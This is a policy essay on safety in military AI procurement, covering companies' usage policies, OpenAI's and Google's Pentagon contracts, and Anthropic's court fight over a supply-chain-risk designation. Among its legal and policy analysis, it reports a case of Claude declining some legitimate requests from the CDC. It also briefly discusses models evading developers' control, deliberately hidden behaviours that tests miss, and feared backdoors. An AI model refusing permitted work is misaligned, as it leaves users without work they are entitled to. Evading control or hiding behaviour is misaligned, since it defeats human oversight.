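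The Navy had an unusually strong reason to protect its submarine crews. When a submarine sinks, the Navy loses both trained sailors and a very expensive warship, so crew safety and military reliability are nearly the same thing. Many of the designers and senior managers also go to sea on the first trials. At Rocky Flats, by contrast, a plutonium leak could have poisoned Denver without damaging any warheads. This difference may explain why safety cultures varied so much within the same armed forces. When NNSA, the agency responsible for the weapons laboratories, reviewed its own management in 2004, it left out the branch that builds naval reactors because the branch's safety programme was already known to be strong.

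SUBSAFE does not address the safety of the people a submarine might attack. An AI company could copy how SUBSAFE divides responsibility by letting engineers refuse to certify a model, whatever the sales team has promised. The technical part would be harder to copy. A shipyard can test a joint against a known pressure, but there is no equally settled test of whether a general-purpose AI model will behave safely.

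### What a funder can require

A funder can also affect safety through what it leaves out of a contract. In 2008 Texas Tech University joined a programme on explosive threats funded by the Department of Homeland Security, which is separate from the Pentagon. *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, the federal Chemical Safety Board's investigation, reports that the professors in charge had told some students never to make more than 100 milligrams of an explosive compound, but none of the students interviewed knew of a strict limit. In January 2010 two students decided to make about 10 grams, a hundred times as much, to have enough for all their tests. It detonated while one of them was stirring it, and he lost three fingers and injured an eye.

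The government's agreement required committees to approve certain experiments in advance, such as those on people or animals. It had no such rule for explosives, only a general condition that made the university responsible for researchers' safety. The university's own contract was meant to give its scientists as much freedom as possible. This freedom meant that nobody outside the laboratory checked a dangerous experiment, though historians usually credit funders for allowing it.

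The Chemical Safety Board called this a missed opportunity. In 2011 the department began requiring a safety plan from every university in its research centres, with supervision of students and a review by independent experts. A funder that can end a project can evidently get safety rules adopted quickly, though the investigation came too early to show whether the rules prevented accidents.

Security funding was not the main cause of the explosion. The board had collected reports of 120 accidents in university laboratories since 2001, including a fire in Los Angeles that killed a researcher. Texas Tech's safety inspectors had no power to close a laboratory, whoever funded it.

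### Khlaaf and Myers West's argument

Khlaaf and Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies are lowering the safety standards of defence work, whereas the usual complaint is that the military corrupts laboratories. Their main premises are that defence engineering has established thresholds for acceptable risk, that AI companies' safety tests do not measure whether systems meet them, and that talk of an arms race with China lets untested systems through anyway.

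A risk threshold is the level of risk above which somebody must act. The idea owes much to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. He proposed that a nuclear power plant should expose nobody to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, roughly the risk that people already accept in daily life. Engineers use similar thresholds for individual safety devices. One common scale allows a device to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed at the strictest level, and once in every ten at the loosest.

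Under MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's safety standard, engineers must eliminate hazards where they can and reduce the risk from the rest. They rate each hazard by how severe an accident would be and how likely it is. An official must then formally accept any remaining risk, and the greater the risk, the more senior that official has to be.

This supports the premise that thresholds exist, but the history of the weapons plants shows that a threshold can have little effect in practice. Khlaaf and Myers West present the Cold War as a time when Americans settled safety levels through democratic debate despite an arms race. That may be true of commercial nuclear power, but not of Rocky Flats, a weapons plant that secretly ignored its own fire standards. A threshold for equipment failure also doesn't settle how many bystanders an attack may kill, which is mainly a question for the laws of war. Khlaaf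 and Myers West recognise this gap and want governments to decide openly "to whom safety is afforded".

Khlaaf and Myers West are more persuasive when they argue that AI companies measure the wrong things. In traditional engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. They object that companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind use the term for something much vaguer. The companies would argue, for example, that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what counts as one or how low the probability must be. Red-teamers, who try to provoke a model into harmful answers, also tend to ignore where the military will use the model. Aviation regulators, by contrast, approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for its type, and would not accept a general test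 of vehicles.

A model might do well on general tests and still be bad at translating Arabic. Khlaaf and Myers West report that Israeli forces used AI models to help choose targets in Gaza by transcribing and translating intercepted messages, despite evidence that the models had poor accuracy in Arabic.

The best reply is that AI companies test for dangers that the older standards were not written to cover. Traditional methods are mainly used to find parts that fail and mistakes that operators make while using a system for its intended purpose. A chatbot could help a terrorist make a nerve agent without any part failing or any military operator making a mistake. A model could also evade its developers' control without anything breaking. A targeting tool could therefore meet every accuracy requirement while the model inside it remained dangerous in both these ways.

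Khlaaf and Myers West answer that misuse is an old problem, since governments have long worried about nuclear proliferation and computer crime, and that claims about loss of control are too speculative to verify. They are right that misuse is an old problem, but a military equipment standard still might not catch it. They define safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, even when the harm comes from what the system is meant to do, so a model that escaped human control and did damage would clearly be unsafe by their own definition. They fairly complain that the companies define the danger too loosely, but that is a reason to improve the tests for it, and a military buyer could require those tests as well as the equipment standard.

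Another possible reply is that models should be compared with people. If tired analysts misidentify one target in twenty and a model misidentifies one in thirty, a strict threshold could keep the worse method in use. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. This is a good reason for caution, since a thousand copies of a model might all make the same mistake on the same day, unlike a thousand analysts. But it doesn't make the comparison worthless, especially for the people who might be struck.

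Khlaaf and Myers West's premise about the arms race is the hardest to prove. They quote Vice President JD Vance, who said in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". They also describe how a Pentagon task force on evaluating AI models gave way to a unit for rapid experiments. These examples show that officials wanted speed, but not that anyone approved a system that would otherwise have failed a test. Rivalry can also lead an army to test more, because, as Khlaaf and Myers West insist, it gains nothing from a weapon that doesn't work. Some military officials were also more cautious than the companies. The Navy's chief information officer said that commercial models had inherent security weaknesses and did not recommend them for operations.

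### Fewer testers and new names

The Pentagon's independent Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new systems work under realistic conditions. In 2025 the Pentagon halved the office's size. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop, in *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, that the cut "speaks for itself" as a sign that officials wanted to adopt AI faster, without the checks in place since the 1980s. This was a loss of safety staff rather than dilution, and it happened at the Pentagon, which is the customer, rather than at the laboratories.

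DefenseScoop also asked whether the Pentagon had vetted the four companies' models before awarding the July 2025 agreements. An official said the Pentagon would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during the prototype work, and declined to say more. Testing a prototype after paying for it is reasonable, and Khlaaf accepts that some research contracts need no testing beforehand. She thought these agreements did need it, because the Pentagon had announced that the models would help with critical national security problems.

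Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, was less alarmed but wished the official had promised to test the models with the companies. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their models' weights, which would let the government do much more of its own testing. Anthropic said it does not share them. With fewer government testers and no access to the weights, the Pentagon has to rely more on the companies' own tests, which Khlaaf and Myers West criticise.

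Two civilian bodies that test AI models dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American AI Safety Institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British government said its institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also work with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. The American government gave its centre a similar list of dangers and the job of assessing AI from rival countries.

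The institutes' methods changed less than their names. The British institute had already written about safety cases for AI in August 2024, and Khlaaf and Myers West criticise it for the same general capability tests they object to elsewhere. Both governments made the change for their own political reasons, not because of a defence contract. The main difference is whom the institutes set out to protect. The announced dangers come mostly from criminals, terrorists and hostile states, and do not include the harm a government's own armed forces might do if they use AI and strike people by mistake.

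## Published limits on military use and how they change

An AI company that does not want armed forces to choose targets with its model can set that limit in several ways. It can announce a principle publicly, ban the practice in its usage policy (the published rules on what customers may do with its models), or persuade the military to accept a ban in a contract. It can also train the model to refuse such requests, and have staff and software monitor how the customer uses the model and block anything forbidden.

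| Layer | Who can change it | Who can see a change | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public principle | The company | Anyone who compares the old and new texts | Reputation and pressure from staff |
| Usage policy | The company, which can also grant exceptions | Anyone, for the general rule; often only the customer, for an exception | The company, by cutting off access |
| Contract term | Both parties together | The parties, unless they publish it or a lawsuit brings it out | Termination or a legal claim |
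| Training of the model | The company, or a customer able to retrain the model | Whoever can test the customer's version | The model's own refusals |
| Monitoring by company staff | The company, within the access the customer allows | The company and the customer | Staff or software that can block a use |

Contract terms are the only limits on military use that a company cannot weaken by itself, but also the only ones that need the military's consent. Suppliers are entitled to ask for that consent. According to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), restrictions on how the government uses a product are basic procurement law, and their scope depends on the type of purchase and what the parties negotiate.

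A permission in a contract can override a limit in a company's published usage policy. When OpenAI tightened its usage policy in November 2026, it wrote in its summary of the update that existing agreements would continue to apply, including anything they expressly permitted. A model may also refuse to do something that the contract allows, which would explain why the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates".

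### How the companies changed their rules

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that the new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others, with developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. The policy was public, but according to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, the change went mostly unnoticed until The Intercept's article two days later. OpenAI's changelog, still part of its *Usage policies* (2026), describes the revision only as making the rules clearer and adding guidance for particular services.

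OpenAI's spokesman at first gave a similar reason, that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. He later added by email that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, and that the update was meant to give "clarity and the ability to have these discussions". OpenAI itself therefore gave the prospect of military work as one of the reasons for the change, which is better evidence of cause than the dates alone.

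The practical effect is less certain. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of military technology, told The Intercept that a rule about weapons might let OpenAI support other parts of a military operation, such as its command systems. That is looser than the old ban, but OpenAI had earlier declined to say whether it would enforce that ban, and some military staff already seemed to be using ChatGPT-based tools for paperwork.

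OpenAI's current policy, which took effect on 20 November 2026, bans developing, buying or using weapons, as well as any national security use that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved. The company can grant exceptions to particular partners case by case. The written policy is stricter than the 2024 version, but outsiders cannot tell from it which customers are exempt.

Google made its pledge on 7 June 2018, after staff protests over Project Maven, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google's *AI Principles* listed four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

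- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury";
- technologies for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

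Google's pledge never ruled out all military work. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said the company would continue noncombat projects such as search and rescue, but did not specify how anyone would hold Google to its promises, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. The words "principal purpose" also left room for other military work, because software that sorts drone footage can help an air force find targets even if injury is not its main purpose. A later version of the list ended with a warning that it "may evolve".

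On 4 February 2025 Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance (Fortune, 2025). It explained the change in a post called *Responsible AI*, saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and international bodies had published their own frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition. It argued that companies and governments sharing democratic values should build AI that "supports national security".

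In the same post, Google still promised to weigh benefits against risks and to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. These commitments match the first and last items on the old list, which both require a judgement. Google dropped the other two items, which named forbidden products, without saying so. In a letter to the company, Senator Markey's office complained that the post came closest to mentioning the change in a vague commitment to pursue AI responsibly.

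Google's stated reasons are about the whole industry and mention no military customer, so they do not show that it was seeking a particular contract. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Google evidently still had some limit on weapons work, but the public can no longer read what it is.

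Anthropic kept its general restrictions and wrote exceptions for governments. From 2024, its usage policy let the company adjust the rules for selected agencies if it judged that the contract and other safeguards adequately addressed the risks. The first exceptions allowed lawful analysis of foreign intelligence but kept the bans on weapons design and domestic surveillance. Anthropic said it wanted to permit beneficial uses by carefully chosen agencies. In 2025 it announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. These models refuse less often when handling classified material, because intelligence analysts need models that can work with it.

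Anthropic therefore loosened the restrictions in its usage policy and training, and relied on its contract to keep the remaining limits. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, writes that the company was content with its existing contract and believed that it preserved those limits. The Pentagon could not remove the limits unless Anthropic signed a change, and the two fell out when the Pentagon asked it to do so. OpenAI criticised other laboratories, without naming them, for reducing their models' safeguards and depending mainly on usage policies. By November 2026, however, its own usage policy resembled Anthropic's, with a general ban and exceptions for approved government customers.

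### What executives want from the Pentagon

Andrew Bowne studied how executives think about such deals in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*. It appeared online in 2025, but he submitted it as a doctoral thesis in February 2023, before OpenAI and Google changed their rules. He surveyed people who make business decisions at AI firms, then interviewed some of them about the reasons for their answers.

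Bowne concluded that the firms saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its purchasing rules, which he ranked among the biggest obstacles to working with it. If he is right, many firms stayed away because of paperwork and delay, so their absence is weak evidence about their ethics.

His survey also separated two questions that people often confuse in public arguments: whether executives trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically, and whether they were comfortable with it using their own technology for lethal purposes. An executive could trust the armed forces to obey the law and still not want her product to help kill anyone. She would need a specific ban on lethal use, while an executive concerned only with trust could accept an "any lawful use" term.

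The firms preferred negotiated, adaptable contracts over ones with fixed requirements. Hegseth's memo of January 2026 instead set a fixed requirement, "any lawful use", and according to Lawfare it gave the department 180 days to make the term standard.

Bowne wrote as a member of the armed forces who wanted to help the Pentagon attract suppliers. Executives who would never consider military work may have been less likely to take part in his study. His findings also cover firms of every size, few of which could have refused a large customer as easily as Google or OpenAI could.

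### OpenAI's agreement of 27 February 2026

OpenAI announced three red lines for its classified agreement: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. Tech Policy Press found this puzzling because the first two seemed to be the same demands that had just made Anthropic's negotiations fail. The wording of the contract probably explains much of the difference in outcome.

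According to the extract that OpenAI published, the Pentagon may not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause does not require human control in any other case. Since the department writes its own policy, it could loosen this limit without asking OpenAI. The clause on high-stakes decisions also applies only to decisions that already require a human's approval under law, regulation or department policy.

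OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would make no difference. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) disputes this, arguing from 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that "lawful purposes" means whatever is lawful when the customer uses the product. The contract gives OpenAI some support by citing the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023. But OpenAI has the weaker case on the published wording, because that date appears in a sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control refers to law and policy in general, without a date.

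OpenAI also relies on a technical limit. It supplies its models only through the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar view from a Google DeepMind researcher, who said that today's language models are too large and slow to run inside something like a drone. For now, this limit keeps the models from running on the weapon itself, but a model in a data centre could still pick targets for a weapon to attack. OpenAI has since stated that it does not rule out all uses related to targeting.

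The surveillance clause has changed the most. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but tied that limit to a list of existing laws. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out to Fortune (2026) that the government can lawfully buy huge amounts of data about Americans from commercial brokers. Using AI to analyse that data could amount to mass surveillance without breaking any law.

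On 2 March, OpenAI published an addition to its Pentagon contract under which its system "shall not be intentionally used" to spy on Americans inside the United States. The new text expressly covers "commercially acquired" personal information. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reported that the two sides had still not signed the revision a day after the announcement, so the published limit was not yet binding.

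The Intercept argues that the agreement ultimately allows any use the government considers legal. The published clauses on autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions largely support this. The criticism goes too far on surveillance, because the amendment forbids the Pentagon from using purchased data to monitor Americans, a practice the law permits. But the Pentagon could still say that any surveillance was an unintended by-product of other work, and the clause does not protect non-Americans abroad.

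A clause also needs someone to enforce it. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but how easily it could do so depends on the type of agreement. Lawfare explains that in an "other transaction", a flexible agreement the Pentagon often uses for prototypes, the parties decide how to settle disputes. OpenAI's published extracts include no procedure for settling disputes. A company that withdrew its model during a military operation and then lost in court could owe heavy damages, so vague wording would make it reluctant to act even if it suspected a violation.

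OpenAI has become more cautious in its claims about how well it can monitor government use of its models. In February it said that its cloud arrangement would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the red lines. Its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, published on 8 July 2026, state that OpenAI is not the right institution to oversee government use of AI, and that in highly sensitive settings what it can see "may appropriately be limited". They give more of the oversight to government officials, supported by audit logs and software that detects misuse.

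The same document restated the red line on weapons. In February OpenAI had announced, without qualification, that the Pentagon would not use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The July principles rule out systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization", and explain that a human need not approve every action if people have set the type of target, the area and the duration. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) calls the two statements consistent. The July version fits the contract, which had always made the limit conditional, but it is looser than most people would have understood the February red line to be. The principles are more detailed than before on surveillance, and they also reject using AI to fabricate evidence or to retaliate against people who exercise their rights.

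OpenAI expects its decisions on individual cases to build up into precedents, much as court rulings do. It promises to share them within the company, as far as law and security allow, but makes no such promise to the public. The meaning of words like "appropriate" could therefore change a good deal while the published text stays the same.

### Google's agreement of April 2026

Google signed its own classified agreement on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google has not published the text, and most of what is known about it comes from a report by The Information. Reuters could not verify that report, but Google confirmed that it had amended its existing contract.

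The agreement reportedly lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons unless people keep "appropriate" oversight and control. The restriction is broader than OpenAI's in that it expressly includes target selection. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the sentence could mean that mass surveillance is acceptable if a person supervises it. Another clause, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

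The two agreements differ most over the models' safeguards. OpenAI claims full discretion over its filters and monitoring, whereas Google reportedly has to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that if a safeguard stopped the government from doing something lawful, Google would have to remove it. The contract would then override Google's training and monitoring as well as its usage policy. Bullock also thought that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, included a guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI had released only part of its contract, and that other sections might undermine the assurances.

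Google said it was proud to support national security as part of "a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It also told Axios that it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) observed that Google and OpenAI profess the same red lines. Their contracts differ in ways that their public statements do not show.

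Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), calls this "regulation by contract" and doubts that it suits questions such as surveillance. One reason for doubt is that the Pentagon has several suppliers. If OpenAI's contract forbids a lawful use and Google's allows it, the Pentagon can give the task to Gemini, so OpenAI's limit governs only its own conduct.

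### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic changed a different kind of safety commitment during its dispute with the Pentagon. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards it should have before it trains or releases more capable models. In February 2026 news outlets reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, even if competitors did not, when those safeguards were not ready. Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer would not make the world safer if less careful developers carried on.

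The timing gives reason for suspicion. Hegseth had demanded "any lawful use" terms in January, and Anthropic gave its final refusal on 26 February. A company that might lose a powerful customer could well want fewer restrictions on how fast it develops its models.

But the Pentagon was asking Anthropic to remove its two limits on use. The scaling policy governs when Anthropic may build or release a model, and changing it would not have given the Pentagon either of the uses it wanted. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's demand in the same month, so it is hard to see the policy's revision as a concession. Competition between AI companies is enough to explain the revision, and Anthropic would have faced that competition without any military contract.

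Timing is the only public evidence connecting the revision to the contract dispute, but an indirect link is still possible. The administration's hostility to AI regulation may have convinced Anthropic that the government would never hold its rivals to similar rules, and the quarrel with the Pentagon may have strengthened that impression. Drafts from before January would show whether Anthropic had already decided on the revision.

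## What happens when a laboratory refuses its military customer

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, under contracts that limited how they could use it. The fullest public account of how those limits led to a lawsuit is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. She found that by January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Despite those two limits, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had awarded it a prototype agreement in July 2025.

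### From the directive to the designation

Anthropic and the Pentagon began to disagree in autumn 2025, when they discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, Hegseth promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" and made "any lawful use" the rule for every AI contract.

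The American military operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January added to the mistrust. Bot Mutiny describes media reports, which Anthropic gave to the court, that the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about its technology's role in the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon, before the Pentagon took any action, that the company did not object to how its technology had been used.

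Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

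Anthropic published Amodei's refusal on 26 February. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. The company would keep two exceptions. One was mass domestic surveillance, such as using AI to combine purchased records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations into a picture of each person's life. The other was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei supported partially autonomous weapons and thought fully autonomous ones might eventually be critical to national defence.

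On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Yet the next morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here".

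Anthropic and the Pentagon did not reach a deal. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies for classified networks, all of which allowed "lawful operational use". This was roughly the term Anthropic had refused, although OpenAI's and Google's contracts show that the details could differ considerably.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Congress requires challenges under the newer one to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

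| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California (Judge Lin) | D.C. Circuit |
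| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures, but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Michael had warned that Anthropic might have a backdoor into Claude or might disable it during a war. But the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it, or see what military users typed. The Pentagon also tested each new model before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin held that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under section 3252, that the government should have heard the company first, and that Hegseth had no power to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

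The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation under the 2018 law, whose definition is broader. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The majority counted this as manipulating the product, and wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). Anthropic's inability to alter a delivered model did not help its case, because the Pentagon would need new versions and Anthropic trains each of them.

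Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive and subversive because it appears in the law beside words like "sabotage". According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The rulings are compatible on the meaning of the two laws. The majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But its own reading could cover almost any AI supplier, because all the leading companies train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI even kept control of its filters in its Pentagon agreement. As another safeguard, the 2018 law requires the head of the agency to find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.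 The majority applied this requirement leniently, accepting that a "clean break" spared Hegseth a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

The two courts do conflict on free speech. Both accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the government had harmed the company, but they disagreed about whether the government acted because of that advocacy. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints Katsas's argument, which relies on the order of events. Anthropic had called for limits since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a contract anyway. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January on the dangers of AI weapons, and acted only when he refused its term.

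Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same record. The contractual limits had existed for two years without anyone calling Anthropic a danger, and the penalties came the day after Amodei made his refusal public. In the memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The dates don't show whether the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its speech, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the Pentagon in the same statement. Michael's memo is better evidence, and it gives both the refusal and the publicity as reasons. When motives are mixed, the result may depend on the legal test. Lin asked whether speech was a substantial motive and then required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway, while the majority in Washington required Anthropic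 to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. The refusal alone could easily explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it explains much less well why Hegseth tried to stop a contractor from using Claude in non-military work. Only Lin had to consider that order.

Both cases may continue for years. Lin's August ruling was still in effect on 25 September, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* had reported that the government was expected to appeal. The government had already appealed against her March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, arguing that the panel had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was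 still pending in late November. Morse based his prediction of a rehearing on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business.

### Who should set the limits

The judges had to decide what the two laws allow. Both sides have a reasonable case on the broader question of whether a supplier should limit how an army uses its product.

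The Pentagon's case starts from democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses AI but cannot remove Amodei. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, argues that the people most accountable to the public, rather than companies seeking a profit, should define the terms of war.

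Voters can punish misuse only if they hear about it, and the Pentagon has kept most of its AI contract terms secret. Hegseth set the "any lawful use" policy, not Congress, and his department writes some of the rules on autonomous weapons that determine what counts as lawful. These are good reasons to doubt that voters currently control the limits on military AI, but they don't give Anthropic a better claim to set them.

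Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming "embedded in military systems" while it keeps "a private veto over lawful operations". That description fits the dispute poorly, because Anthropic's limits were in its terms from the beginning and the Pentagon wanted to change them. Anthropic also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised to keep providing the models at nominal cost during the move, and said that private companies should not make operational decisions.

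The closest thing to a veto came up at a meeting on 4 December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If hundreds of drones attacked a base, too fast for anyone to approve each shot, an officer who wanted to hand the defence over to Claude would have to call Anthropic first. Anthropic may have intended the offer as flexibility, but no commander could rely on it. It would have been better to agree on such cases in advance, and the two sides were exchanging draft language that might have covered them.

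The Pentagon worries that a supplier's restrictions could hinder an operation. Reuters quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly and causing important operations to fail. The best-documented refusal was much less dramatic and involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Claude declined some of the agency's requests in 2025, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

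The Pentagon's demand also did not match this worry. Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. If Claude stopped working in the middle of an operation, the cause would be its training, which deleting two clauses from a contract would not change. Government lawyers partly conceded this in California, where they argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. If so, the Pentagon would have had the same fear even if Anthropic had signed.

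Those lawyers told a hearing in July that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Two of the judges in Washington had similarly suggested in May that the unpredictability of AI, together with distrust of the supplier, might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

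Opacity is a serious problem, but it is just as serious in the models that replaced Claude. It also supports Anthropic's view that AI should not yet control weapons by itself. Unreliability and hidden behaviour are different problems, since testers can count how often a model mistakes a bus for a tank, while a deliberately hidden behaviour might never appear in a test. Still, a buyer who thinks nobody can properly inspect these models has a weak case for demanding to use them for every lawful purpose.

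Anthropic's argument that the law lags behind the technology is strongest on surveillance. The government's purchases of Americans' records mattered less when an analyst had to search them by hand, but AI could search the whole population's records. The obvious objection is that Congress should change the law. A company that adds its own limits whenever it thinks the law is out of date is making policy, and another company might use the same reasoning to block a use that most voters want.

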